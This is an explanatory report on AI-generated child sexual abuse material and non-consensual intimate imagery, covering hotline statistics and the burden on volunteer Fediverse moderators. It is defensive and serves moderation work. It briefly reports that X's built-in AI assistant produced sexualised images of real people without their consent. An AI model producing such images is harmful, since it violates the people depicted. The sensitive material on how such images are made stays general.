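# How AI-generated abuse material burdens small platform moderators and open-source communities

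## What is AI-generated abuse material, and who moderates small services?

AI-generated abuse material is sexual imagery of a child, or of a real adult who did not agree to it, that someone has made or altered with an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Image and video models learn from large collections of pictures and produce new ones from a written description, a photograph or both. Most of what people make with them is harmless, but some users make abuse imagery, and part of it reaches small websites, forums and social media servers that volunteers run in their spare time. Those volunteers have to decide what an image is, remove it and in many cases report it.

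### Definitions

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos that depict the sexual abuse of anyone under 18. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real, identifiable adult made or shared without their consent. "Generated material" means CSAM or NCII that an AI model produced or altered.

Consent matters for NCII because adults can agree to make and share sexual pictures of themselves. The same picture can therefore be ordinary content or abuse, depending on what the person in it agreed to, and nobody can tell that from the image. Identifiability matters because consent has to come from a particular person. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) makes identifiability a condition of the definition, so an intimate image of an invented adult is not NCII.

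An image can be CSAM regardless of consent or whether the child exists. IFTAS's *CSAM*, a guide for volunteer moderators, advises against the phrase "child pornography" because "pornography" implies consent, which a child cannot give. According to the guide, computer-generated CSAM is still CSAM in most countries, although the exact boundary varies between legal systems. A moderator can therefore act on a sexual image of an obviously young child without knowing who it shows, but usually needs someone to explain who the person is before judging a nude image of an adult.

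### How people make the images

A fully synthetic image is generated from a text description, without a source photograph. If someone asks a model for a man in a yellow raincoat waiting at a bus stop, the man in the image is normally not a real person, though models sometimes reproduce faces from their training pictures. Mai and colleagues discuss an experiment by Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel, who used a similarity score to match synthetic faces to real faces in the training data. The two researchers found matches in every dataset they tried, but some matches contained no visible face, and human reviewers disagreed about others. There is no agreed threshold for when a synthetic face counts as a particular person's.

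An edited photograph starts from a picture of a real person, and the result still shows that person's likeness. For example, a woman might upload a photograph of a colleague at his desk and have software replace the office behind him with a beach. This technique, called inpainting, fills a selected region of a picture with new content and is now standard in photo editors. A face swap would instead put the colleague's face on a figure skater in another picture.

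People can also teach a model one person's appearance through fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to new material. The most popular form of fine-tuning produces a LoRA, a small add-on file that specialises the model. A man could use an ordinary consumer computer to train a LoRA on a handful of photographs of his adult brother, then generate recognisable images of him as an astronaut or a Roman senator. People can share the finished file separately from the model it modifies.

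The method used to make an intimate image of an adult largely determines whether it can be NCII. The method settles less when the image shows a child, because an image that wasn't made from a photograph may still involve a real child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that assesses suspected CSAM, reported in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that its analysts often see new images of well-known victims, and that offenders often train models on pictures of real abused children.

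### Who does the work

Small services are sites, servers and forums that volunteers or a few staff run without a professional safety team. The best figures on them come from Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators and surveys them every year. Its latest results, in the *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026), cover 184 services. Of the participants, 47% looked after fewer than 100 accounts. Only 8% of services paid their moderators, mostly when they had donations left over. More than half of respondents moderated alone or in a very small team, according to IFTAS's *Behind the Numbers* (2026), and just 13% called moderation their main focus. The others fit it around maintaining servers, looking after the community and answering legal requests.

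The survey was voluntary, so these shares are approximate, and overstretched moderators may have been more or less likely to reply. It is still useful evidence because the services hold about 42% of all known accounts on their part of the social web. IFTAS has the same shortage as its members, with one full-time staff member, who is unpaid.

Volunteers also moderate communities on Reddit and Discord, and IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026) counts both among the volunteer-driven networks it studies. On these platforms, however, a company owns the machines and employs safety staff. *Pride and Professionalization in Volunteer Moderation* describes how experienced volunteers at Discord have been able to contact employees directly. A volunteer may still be the first person to see an image, but company staff can remove it from the whole service, whereas the owner of an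 independent forum has no staff to do this.

A second group maintains shared materials that other people build on: open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read, use and change), datasets and collections of AI models. Moderators depend on software maintainers for the controls they use. In *Securing Federated Platforms*, Roth and Lai (2024) drew on group interviews with 32 developers, maintainers, researchers and moderators and found these controls less developed than those of large commercial platforms, with no sustainable funding to improve them. They were mainly studying spam and coordinated manipulation, but judged that many of the same gaps hamper work against child exploitation. Several projects are trying to fill these gaps, and *It's Not Just Mastodon*, a notice for the 2025 IFTAS survey, names ROOST and Bonfire's Federated Moderation Toolkit among those IFTAS has worked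 with.

Large image datasets can contain abuse images that their curators didn't notice when collecting the data. People who run model collections have to judge whether a file can generate such images, and testing a suspicious file could itself create illegal material.

### Servers, federation and copies

Much of the difficulty for small services comes from the way the Fediverse works. The Fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers, also called instances, each with its own administrator, rules and members. Many use Mastodon, software that resembles X. The servers exchange posts, which is called federation, through a common protocol, ActivityPub. As with email, a person with an account on one server can follow and answer people on others. According to O'Reilly's *The ActivityPub Protocol*, when someone publishes a post, their server delivers it to every addressee's inbox,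 and each addressee's server stores it.

Servers copy pictures too. GoToSocial's *Media Caching and Pruning*, written by the developers of that Fediverse server program, explains why with an example. Someone on a small server posts a funny picture, and an account with 1,000 followers, 200 on each of five other servers, shares it. If every follower's browser fetched the picture from the small server, up to 1,000 requests could hit that server at once and perhaps crash it. Instead, each of the five servers fetches the picture once and shows its own copy to the 200 followers there. The small server handles only five requests, and the picture is now stored on six servers.

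GoToSocial deletes these copies after seven days by default. *Remote media cache backups*, from Masto.host, a company that runs Mastodon servers for customers, gives the same period for pictures in posts, but adds that Mastodon will try to download a deleted copy again if a user opens the post. Mastodon also fetches pictures before anyone has asked to see them. A participant in the developers' forum thread *Image fetching* objected that a server can end up storing CSAM that none of its users has ever viewed. Caching protects a small server from traffic spikes, but it can also leave an administrator in possession of an illegal file from a stranger's site.

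Mastodon states in its documentation that moderators can affect only the copy on their own server. If a moderator on one of the five servers deletes the picture, the original and four copies remain, and the people responsible for them each have to act separately. Roth and Lai stress that no central authority can remove a post or a user from the whole network.

An administrator can defederate from the server where the material originates, which means the two servers stop exchanging posts. Mastodon calls the full version a suspension. It keeps everything from the other server out of local storage except usernames, while a milder setting refuses only the server's files. Suspension also cuts every follow between members of the two servers, and lifting it does not restore them, so harmless users lose contacts too. Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals* gives a pattern of harmful behaviour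 by the server itself as an example of when Mastodon may take this step. The blocked server stays online and continues to exchange posts with every server that has not blocked it.

### Hotlines

In most countries, a volunteer who finds CSAM cannot legally collect it as evidence, because possessing it is a crime whatever the motive. Hotlines, which may legally receive and assess reports of CSAM, exist partly for this reason.

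In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has collected reports of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through its CyberTipline since 1998. Federal law requires US companies to report there once they become aware of suspected CSAM on their services, and NCMEC passes reports to police in the US and abroad. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which the internet industry founded in 1996, does comparable work in Britain. According to IWF's *Who we are*, a memorandum between prosecutors and police chiefs recognises its authority to handle this material. Its analysts search for CSAM as well as responding to reports, and they ask hosting companies to remove it. Many other countries have their own hotlines. According to *Webinar Recap* (2026) from INHOPE, the hotlines' international association, its annual report draws on 2025 data from 57 hotlines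 in 52 countries.

IFTAS publishes guidance and alerts and maintains a list of servers it advises administrators to block. It is not a hotline, so volunteers who find CSAM report it to the police or to a body such as NCMEC or the IWF.

### Tools and models

A perceptual hash is a short code that software computes from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. A hash list is a database of codes for images that trained reviewers have confirmed as abuse material. A service can compute the code of each new upload and compare it with the list, without storing or showing any of the confirmed images.

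A classifier is a model that estimates whether an image belongs to a category, such as nudity or CSAM, even if nobody has seen the image before. It outputs a score, so someone must choose the score at which the software flags an image. Some flagged images will be false positives, meaning harmless images misclassified as abuse.

A provenance mark records where an image came from, either in metadata attached to the file or in a watermark, a faint signal in the picture itself. The mark can help show that an image is AI-generated, but not that it is legal, because sharing CSAM is illegal whether it is a photograph or AI-generated.

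An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. A company that keeps its model on its own machines can refuse a request or block an output. Mai and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models can no longer see what people do with them after the download.

### Known images and new ones

Hash lists spare people from seeing the same abuse repeatedly. Once an image is on a list, services can recognise it "without needing to view the actual image or video itself", according to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which only 48% were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. One child's images have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

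NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the shared list, and IWF's *How we assess & remove content* describes trained analysts assessing every report by hand. The lists let a small number of specialists view the material so that others don't have to.

A newly generated image is not on any hash list, and an offender can keep making new ones. If a hotline assesses the image and adds its hash, later copies become as easy to recognise as copies of any other listed image. Until then, a classifier may flag it, but a person usually has to look at it, and on a small service that person is likely to be a volunteer.

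Moderators cannot always tell by looking whether an image is AI-generated or shows a child. IWF analysts used to cite an overly polished finish as a sign of AI images, but in 2025 they found that this was no longer reliable because many generated images were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. Age is also hard to judge. The IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the British police database in 2025, and a significant proportion did not count as criminal, in some cases because assessors could not be certain that the person was a child. Those assessors have training, written criteria and a separate quality team that checks their decisions. IFTAS tells volunteer moderators facing the same decision not to save the image or show it to fellow moderators for a second opinion, since passing it on may be a crime.

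## How much of it is there, and how much reaches small services?

Nobody counts generated material across the whole internet. The figures that journalists and politicians quote come mostly from two hotlines, the IWF and NCMEC. The IWF counts images and videos that its analysts have judged criminal. NCMEC counts reports, nearly all of them from companies, which mean very different things when they mark a report as AI-related. The IWF's figures are probably too low, and NCMEC's best-known figure was several times too high.

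### The IWF's counts

In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before. "Realistic" has a legal meaning here, because British law treats a generated image as a photograph if people cannot tell the two apart. The IWF files cartoons, drawings and obvious computer graphics separately, and it found only 82 generated items of that kind in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

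The overall total rose from 2024 to 2025, but the number of still images fell by 35%. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* gives 7,063 realistic items for 2024, of which 13 were videos. In 2025 there were 3,443 videos. Subtracting the videos leaves 7,050 still images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025.

| Realistic generated CSAM assessed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
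| Still images | 7,050 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
| Total | 7,063 | 8,029 | no figure |

IWF analysts think that people who make this material switched from images to video when several open-weight video models came out during 2025, although the IWF doesn't record what individual makers do. The IWF also warns that its video totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Either the switch to video or a change in searching and reporting could have lowered the number of still images. The rise in videos is harder to attribute to a change in searching, because it was so large and came in the same year as the new models. The IWF reports this rise as 26,385%, but the percentage is so high mostly because there were so few videos in 2024.

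The newest figures cover still images only. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF had earlier published a 2025 figure of 4,586. It may have reclassified some images, but the reason for the change is unclear. The difference matters little, since using the earlier figure lowers the increase only from 40% to 38%.

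The IWF found about 3,500 still images per half-year in 2024, 2,300 in 2025 and 6,310 in 2026, so the pace has nearly doubled since 2024. "More in six months than in all of last year" is true, but comparing with 2025 makes the growth look larger because that was a low year. The 2026 half-year total is still below the 7,050 for all of 2024.

Generated material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. It made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 reports that contained or led to CSAM, and 491 of them (about 0.16%) contained realistic generated material.

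### Why the IWF's figures are probably too low

The IWF can count an image as AI-generated only if it has some evidence of that. In its account of 2024, the IWF said that analysts recorded an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata suggested so, and that the true number might be higher. According to *‘Infinite violations’* (Desmarais, 2026), analysts in 2025 relied on obvious mistakes in the picture, a statement from the victim, or information from whoever made the image. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), analysts can often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the child in it and know that the scene never happened. If an image has no visible flaws and shows a child they don't know, analysts will probably record it as a photograph. As the models improve, the IWF may miss a growing share of generated images even while its count goes up.

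Analysts also cannot go past paywalls or into encrypted spaces, and the IWF calls what it collects "a partial view". How much it finds depends on how long its analysts spend in any one place. According to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*, IWF analysts once spent a month examining a single dark web forum and found 20,254 generated images. Twelve specialists then spent 87.5 hours assessing the 11,108 that looked potentially criminal, and classed 2,562 as criminal pseudo-photographs, the legal term for photorealistic fakes. That is more than half the IWF's still-image count for the whole of 2025. The IWF left its forum snapshots out of its 2024 totals.

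Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s block sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These reports include images made with ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and their number also rises if more children hear of the service. Still, they are increasing along with the IWF's count, and because they come from children, they don't depend on where analysts look.

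### NCMEC's 1.5 million reports

NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports to its CyberTipline in January 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. These reports are a much looser measure than a count of generated images, so the roughly 300-fold increase over two years can't be read as equal growth in the number of images.

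The standard form companies use to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Some companies tick it because a user has made abuse imagery with an AI model. Others tick it because a user typed a request for such imagery or uploaded an existing photograph to an AI service, or because the company found old photographs in the data it was collecting to train a model. Unless the company adds an explanation, NCMEC cannot tell these cases apart.

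A July 2025 New York Times article, "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. About 380,000 came from Amazon. Neither the article nor a later NCMEC blog post explained what Amazon had found. A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated.

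Bloomberg published the explanation in January 2026. Amazon had been checking the data for its own AI models against a database of known CSAM and automatically reporting the matches. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The news prompted Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed companies and NCMEC staff about the form a year earlier, calculated that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in that half-year involved no generated CSAM. She mainly criticised the form, arguing that NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the checkbox inconsistently and that a more detailed form might have prevented months of confusion. She also criticised Amazon for sending hundreds of thousands of reports that nobody could use.

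NCMEC replied that it was already rebuilding its reporting system to allow more detail, but that companies decide what to put in their reports. Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC had also learned only the week before that many of the matches were wrong. Amazon had set its scan to match loosely to avoid missing anything.

Amazon then had people check the matches. Amazon says the scan flagged 1,098,047 of the billions of items it covered from the public web in 2025, and that 4,376 of these were CSAM and the other 99.60% were false positives. It withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports, and says it has since improved the scan and will include usable information in future reports. The largest source of AI-related reports in 2025 therefore contributed no AI-generated images and very few images of real abuse.

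The scan rarely flagged harmless files by mistake. If Amazon scanned at least two billion files, the fewest that "billions" allows, it wrongly flagged at most about one harmless file in 1,800. But abuse images were so much rarer than harmless files that false alarms still outnumbered them by 250 to one. This problem affects any tool that looks for something rare in a large collection, so a volunteer who installs a scanner may have it too, on a smaller scale.

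### What the remaining reports describe

About 400,000 of the 1.5 million reports did not come from Amazon. NCMEC sorts most of these by what the reporting company described. The categories below add up to about 330,000, and rounding in the headline figures probably explains part of the difference.

| What the company reported in 2025 | Reports (at least) |
|---|---|
| A user used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
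| AI was involved, but the report did not make clear how | 133,000 |
| A user uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
| The company found CSAM in training data | 12,000 |
| A user generated or possessed generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats about children | 3,000 |

NCMEC's yearly report gives a total of more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. The total combines three rows of the table, and the first row, with 145,000 reports, makes up four-fifths of it. NCMEC doesn't say how many of those cases led to a new image. The row that best fits "generated CSAM" has 7,000 reports, though many more may be among the 133,000 unclear ones.

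Earlier years probably have the same problem. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them carried the AI label, they made up nearly half of that year's 67,000 AI-labeled reports. NCMEC has not published a breakdown for 2024 like the one for 2025, so it is uncertain how much reports from sources other than Amazon grew between the two years.

The labels NCMEC's own staff apply after opening the files are a better guide to quantity. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had marked only about 11,000 files that way, although the form has let them do so since October 2023. So companies ticked the AI box on far too many reports but failed to mark most of the generated files they sent. NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone, which puts the generated share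 over the three years at about 1% at most. The IWF's share for still images is also about 1%, although NCMEC's staff have the same difficulty telling good fakes from photographs.

Both hotlines will also miss most of what people make with open-weight models at home and share privately. As Mai and colleagues explain, researchers can study such use only through indirect signs, such as download counts and the images people later post.

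### Images of adults, and who is in them

Neither hotline counts NCII, so there is no yearly total for adults at all, even a partial one. Researchers have instead measured particular places.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied one anonymous forum where people post photographs and ask strangers to turn them into sexual images. They collected 49,874 images and videos posted there over 41 days in early 2026. They used software to pick out the sexual images and then test whether AI had made or altered them. They counted all 8,203 videos as generated after finding that over 98% of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. In total, they identified 24,105 generated items, or nearly 600 a day.

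Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of these items and in 60.3% of the videos. The definition of celebrity was broad, covering actors, politicians, athletes and any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. Among users' requests, those for non-celebrities outnumbered those for celebrities by nearly three to one.

The 55.8% figure is imprecise because an AI model did the sorting and got 12 of 100 test images wrong. If all the errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as about 44% or as high as about 68%. The figure also counts items rather than people, so one woman in 50 images counts 50 times. Cui and colleagues contrast it with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that the targets have shifted from celebrities to ordinary people, but the comparison is weak because the main site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. Their explanation for a shift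 is still plausible. Older software needed skill and many pictures of the target, which are easiest to find for famous people, while current tools can work from one photograph.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) covers about 50,000 conversations in which users of X asked its built-in AI assistant for an image. About 3% ended in a sexualised image of a real person who had not consented, a category that includes revealing clothing as well as nudity. Private individuals were 22.7% of the targets, celebrities 23.9% and content creators 25.1%. Private individuals were also a large group in the forum study, though the percentages aren't exactly comparable because that study's definition of celebrities would include some of these creators.

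The pattern is similar for children. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Moderators may recognise an actor in a fake image, but they are unlikely to recognise an uploader's classmate or former girlfriend.

### What reaches small services

The best-known measurement of abuse material on volunteer-run servers dates from 2023. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* compared about 325,000 Fediverse posts from a two-day period with known CSAM and found 112 matches, roughly one in every 2,900 posts. Nearly 2,000 posts used at least one of the 20 hashtags that most often signal an exchange of abuse material.

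The study cannot show how much of the material was newly generated, because the researchers were looking for images already on a hash list. It also predates the video models of 2025. There seems to be no newer public measurement of the same kind. IFTAS has since run a scanning pilot on volunteer-run servers, but a scan that relies on hash lists cannot measure newly generated material either.

Small services barely appear in the hotlines' figures. More than 2,000 companies and other online services have registered to report to the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of the total. Volunteer moderators can instead use the public form, which brought in about 170,000 reports that year, but NCMEC's summary doesn't separate their reports from everyone else's. The figures also omit generated images that a forum removes without reporting or never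 notices.

Combining the existing numbers gives only a very rough estimate of how often a small server would see generated CSAM. If one post in 2,900 contains CSAM, and 1% of CSAM is generated, then one post in 290,000 would contain generated CSAM, and a server with a few hundred members might not see one in years. But the first number leaves out all new material, and the second comes from places that the IWF chose to search, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

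An average would also hide how unevenly the material arrives. The IWF's 491 reports in 2025 contained about 16 generated items each. The most active producer on the forum that Cui and colleagues studied made 780 items in 41 days. A small server may well see nothing for months and then receive dozens of files from a single account in one evening.

Nobody knows how many AI-generated abuse images reach small services, or whether that number is rising as fast as the hotlines' counts. Finding out would require a sample of posts from many small servers and reviewers legally allowed to view them. Moderators could help by logging how many images they remove, but they usually cannot keep suspected CSAM, so nobody could check later whether it was AI-generated.

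## What work does one generated image make for a volunteer?

A volunteer who gets a report about an abuse image has to look at it, judge what it shows, keep evidence, tell a hotline, delete the post, ban the account and decide whether to keep exchanging posts with the server it came from. Most of this work is the same whether the image is a photograph or AI-generated. To see what differs, suppose a woman runs an 80-member Mastodon server in her evenings. One member reports a post from another server containing a sexual image of someone the member thinks is a child.

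### The report and the first look

According to the *Reporting guide* for members of social.coop, a Mastodon server, moderators see details of the report and any posts the reporter selected. They can then resolve the report, delete the posts, or limit or suspend the account. Learning the controls takes some effort. Hachyderm (2024), another Mastodon server, needed screenshots of several menus and several types of report to explain the report screen to beginners.

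If a user reports an account without selecting any posts, the administrator has to search the account herself. According to Fedi.Tips' *Reporting problematic content or nasty behaviour to moderators on the Fediverse*, this "creates a lot of work" and can make effective moderation impossible. If the report is about abuse material, searching also means opening images she might not have needed to see.

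A volunteer may not see a report of the image for hours. In IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report*, only 16.8% of services provided moderation 24 hours a day. On the others, a post that arrives at night can stay up until a moderator wakes up.

A newly generated image isn't on any hash list, so the volunteer has to assess it herself. But many small servers have no hash matching at all. IFTAS warns volunteers that most matching services are heavily restricted and require signed legal agreements. Without matching, even a photograph that hotlines identified ten years ago arrives unlabelled, and the volunteer initially has to assess it the same way as a new generated image.

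### Age, realism and real people

If the image seems to show a child, the volunteer doesn't have to work out whether AI made it. IFTAS limits a moderator's role to spotting suspected CSAM and passing it to the administrator, and leaves the legal determination to the police. Computer-generated CSAM is illegal to distribute in most countries, so the next steps are the same for a photograph and a convincing fake.

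Age is harder to judge. Unlike someone in a photograph, an invented person has no age beyond how old they look, and two careful people can disagree about that. IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* records that, in a 26-week pilot that scanned images from eight Mastodon services, reviewers left some database matches unreported because classifying them was beyond their expertise. A volunteer looking at a new image doesn't even have a match to start from, and may have no written standard either. In the 2025 survey, over 40% of respondents who worked in teams had no formal moderation guidance.

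She may also wonder whether a child is in danger now. A photograph of abuse shows that someone abused a child, and the abuse may be continuing. A generated image might show a child who doesn't exist, a victim whose pictures have circulated for years, or a child the uploader knows. IFTAS tells volunteers not to identify victims or trace where the material came from, so she can't find out herself.

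It makes sense for her to report the image as if the child were real. If she is wrong, a hotline analyst loses some time, whereas ignoring a real case could leave a child with an abuser. She can help the analyst by including details the picture doesn't show, such as a caption in which the uploader calls it AI-generated. A hotline can do little with a report that lacks such details, as NCMEC found with Amazon's reports.

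When an image shows an adult, a volunteer administrator usually depends on a complaint from that person or a friend. Someone complaining about a photograph can say they never agreed to share it, but if the image is generated, they may have to explain that the face is theirs and the body isn't. The administrator has probably never met this person, and resemblance is a matter of degree. She can remove the image without being sure, because wrongly taking down one of the poster's pictures does less harm than leaving someone's sexual image online.

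### Evidence and deletion

Deleting the post at once, as many people would, can destroy evidence. IFTAS advises administrators to preserve the suspected CSAM first, report it to the police or a hotline, and then make it inaccessible, often in consultation with the police. Preserving it means storing the file securely with the account details, the times and any internet addresses, so that investigators can later show that nobody changed it. The legal duty to do this varies by country, and IFTAS's *CSAM Reporting Requirements* advises operators in countries that require storage to restrict who can open the files. In this example the uploader's account is on another server, so the administrator has a copy of the post but not the uploader's internet address.

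IFTAS assigns preservation to the administrator and forbids moderators to save anything. This division protects moderators legally, but it requires at least two people. Of the 110 people whose roles appear in the 2025 survey, 68 were both administrator and moderator, and 29 of those were also community managers and handled legal matters. Only 19 were moderators but not administrators. The woman in the example has nobody to hand the image to, so she has to both judge it and store it.

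Operators of small sites have trouble finding out how to do this. The person who started *Dealing with illegal (CSAM) content?*, a thread on the support forum for the Discourse software, was building a forum for a relative's tiny business. They thought the chance of anyone posting CSAM there was "infinitesimal", but wanted encrypted storage, access logs and a way to remove illegal files from backups in case it happened. The guidance they had found seemed to be for large, rich companies. This is one person preparing for something that hadn't happened, but the tasks are realistic, and someone has to do them even if the server receives only one such image.

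One person can generate dozens of variants of an image in an evening, which can multiply the files a volunteer has to handle. IFTAS's pilot filed 53 reports covering 80 files, or about 1.5 files per report. The IWF's reports of generated material averaged about 16 items each in 2025. IFTAS looked at social media posts and the IWF mostly at web pages, so the difference doesn't measure AI's effect, but it suggests that a volunteer could face many more files per report.

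IFTAS gives no separate procedure for an account with many variants. The administrator can suspend an account after seeing one clear case, so suspension takes the same effort whether the account posted two images or forty. But a complete report should cover the other files, and someone has to check which of them belong in it. Most of the extra time therefore goes into looking at and listing images, which is the part of the job most likely to distress her.

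On social.coop, deleting a local member's post removes it from the Fediverse, but deleting a remote user's post only hides it from social.coop's own members. Even a local post disappears from other servers only if they act on the deletion notice they receive, so the administrator in the example can clean up only her own server.

### The account and the server it came from

Only the server that hosts an account can delete it, so Fedi.Tips recommends also sending that server an anonymous copy of the report, which Mastodon's reporting form allows. The administrator can suspend the account on her own server, which stops it reaching her members. Limiting it is not enough. On social.coop, a limited account stays visible to its existing followers and can move to another server. Moderators there sometimes limit an account so that its owner can move, which is considerate towards someone who has broken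 a local rule but wrong for someone posting abuse material.

If the uploader were one of her own members, suspending them too early could alert them, because Mastodon emails people about moderation decisions by default. IFTAS advises against confronting uploaders, who may then delete evidence, so she should preserve the files and report them before the email goes out. She may also have to answer an appeal, which Mastodon allows once within 20 days. The member might argue that no real child appears in the picture, but in most countries that isn't a defence.

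Then she decides whether to block the server. One bad account is weak evidence against a server with thousands of members, and defederation would cut off all of them. The other administrator's response matters more. She has little reason to block the server if they remove the account within a day, but a strong one if they leave the image up because they regard AI images as fiction. IFTAS has found that one service may permit content that leads another to defederate, and generated images are likely to produce such disagreements where laws differ.

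Shared blocklists let a volunteer rely on other people's judgement. In the 2025 survey, 58% of services used them, up from 50% a year earlier. IFTAS's own list includes servers known to host and distribute CSAM. In November 2026 the FBI reportedly seized the domain of a Mastodon server that hosted explicit and potentially illegal content, and 92.6% of the services IFTAS monitors had already blocked the server, according to IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026). Most administrators therefore didn't have to investigate it themselves. The lists work less well for a new account on an ordinary server, which is probably the more common case. IFTAS also worries that small communities adopt lists they can't check.

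### Who does these jobs

The 2025 survey counted 290 moderators across 184 services, about 1.6 per service. Half of the respondents had a team of two or more. IFTAS estimated one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 the year before.

This ratio is the survey's most alarming figure and one of its least reliable. IFTAS suggests three possible causes: moderators leaving, the number of accounts growing, or services of different sizes answering the survey. A few very large servers can also change the average greatly. The surveyed services hosted 7,043,703 accounts, or about 24,000 per moderator, so the ratio makes sense only if it counts active accounts, although IFTAS later described it as counting hosted accounts.

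The ratio is also of little use for judging the smallest servers. Nearly half of respondents hosted fewer than 100 accounts, so many servers have far more moderators per member than the average. The woman with 80 members has enough moderators by that measure, but she has nobody to replace her when she is ill, at work or unwilling to look at another image.

IFTAS published its next survey in October 2026. Some of the results appear in comments that IFTAS (2026) sent to the European Commission about a proposed child-safety law, and others appear in Hof's *Fediverse Report* (2026), a regular summary of Fediverse news.

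| IFTAS survey | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 184 | more than 420 |
| Accounts hosted | 7.0 million | nearly 6 million |
| Monthly income of services that shared figures | $13,933 | about €37,000 |
| Their monthly costs | $21,402 | about €85,000 |
| Share of costs that income covered | 65% | 44% |
| Most wanted tool | spam detection | spam detection |
| Second most wanted tool | CSAM detection | disinformation detection |

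The finances look worse in 2026 than in 2025, but the two surveys covered different sets of services, which averaged about 38,000 accounts in 2025 and about 14,000 in 2026. The financial figures in both surveys also come only from people willing to share them. A safer conclusion is that most of these services lose money. According to Hof, 65% of those that reported their finances in 2026 ran at a monthly loss. The operators often cover the loss themselves.

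Most of the work is still voluntary. In 2026, 58% of services with more than ten accounts had moderation teams made up entirely of volunteers. The other 42% do not necessarily pay all their moderators. Nor do these figures show that pay has spread since 2025, when 8% of services paid moderators, because the two surveys measured different things. IFTAS also found that 64.8% of services were informal projects with no legal organisation behind them. An administrator of such a project has no company to store evidence or answer police requests for her.

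Every question was optional, but in 2025 at least 90% of participants answered most of them, so skipped questions probably didn't distort the results much.

### Spam comes first

In 2025, respondents ranked the tools and services they wanted, and spam detection replaced CSAM detection at the top. Detection of non-consensual intimate images fell three places to sixth. In 2026, spam detection still ranked above CSAM detection, and disinformation detection rose from seventh to second, so CSAM detection must now be third or lower.

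Spam arrives every day, whereas CSAM reports are rare on most servers. IFTAS's pilot had 53 reports over 26 weeks, or about one per service every four weeks. A ranking of wanted tools doesn't measure time spent or harm done, so spam can rank first even if one CSAM report is far worse to deal with than a hundred spam accounts. Spam also takes up time the same volunteer needs for CSAM reports, and an urgent report can be hard to find among many spam reports.

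Operators increasingly want outside help. Hof reports that 67% of the 2026 respondents wanted to give trusted people from other servers some moderator access, and 60% wanted to delegate defence against bots and spam to shared services. Sharing the work would help a lone administrator with most reports, but it is riskier for suspected CSAM, which moderators shouldn't show one another. A shared queue would need to hide those images from outside helpers.

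### Uploads meant to harm the operator

Some people upload CSAM to a server to hurt the people who run it. IFTAS knows of "several instances" in which the aim was to traumatise moderators or to get the server reported to the police immediately. It compares this to swatting, in which someone makes a false emergency call to send armed police to a victim's home. The server may go offline, and its administrator, a target of the crime, may face criminal charges.

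IFTAS gives no total, dates or outcomes for these cases, and doesn't describe any of the images as AI-generated. The evidence shows that such attacks happen but not how often. AI could make them easier, because an attacker could produce the material instead of obtaining it from other offenders, but there seems to be no documented example of this.

The threat changes how an administrator should handle an ordinary report. If she quietly deletes the image, she may have no record of who posted it or when she found out. Preserving the file as the law requires and reporting it promptly gives her evidence that the image came from someone else and that she acted on it. The Discourse forum operator also wanted a plan in case someone set out to cause trouble this way. For a person running a server from home, spending an evening on such a plan may help more than any detection tool.

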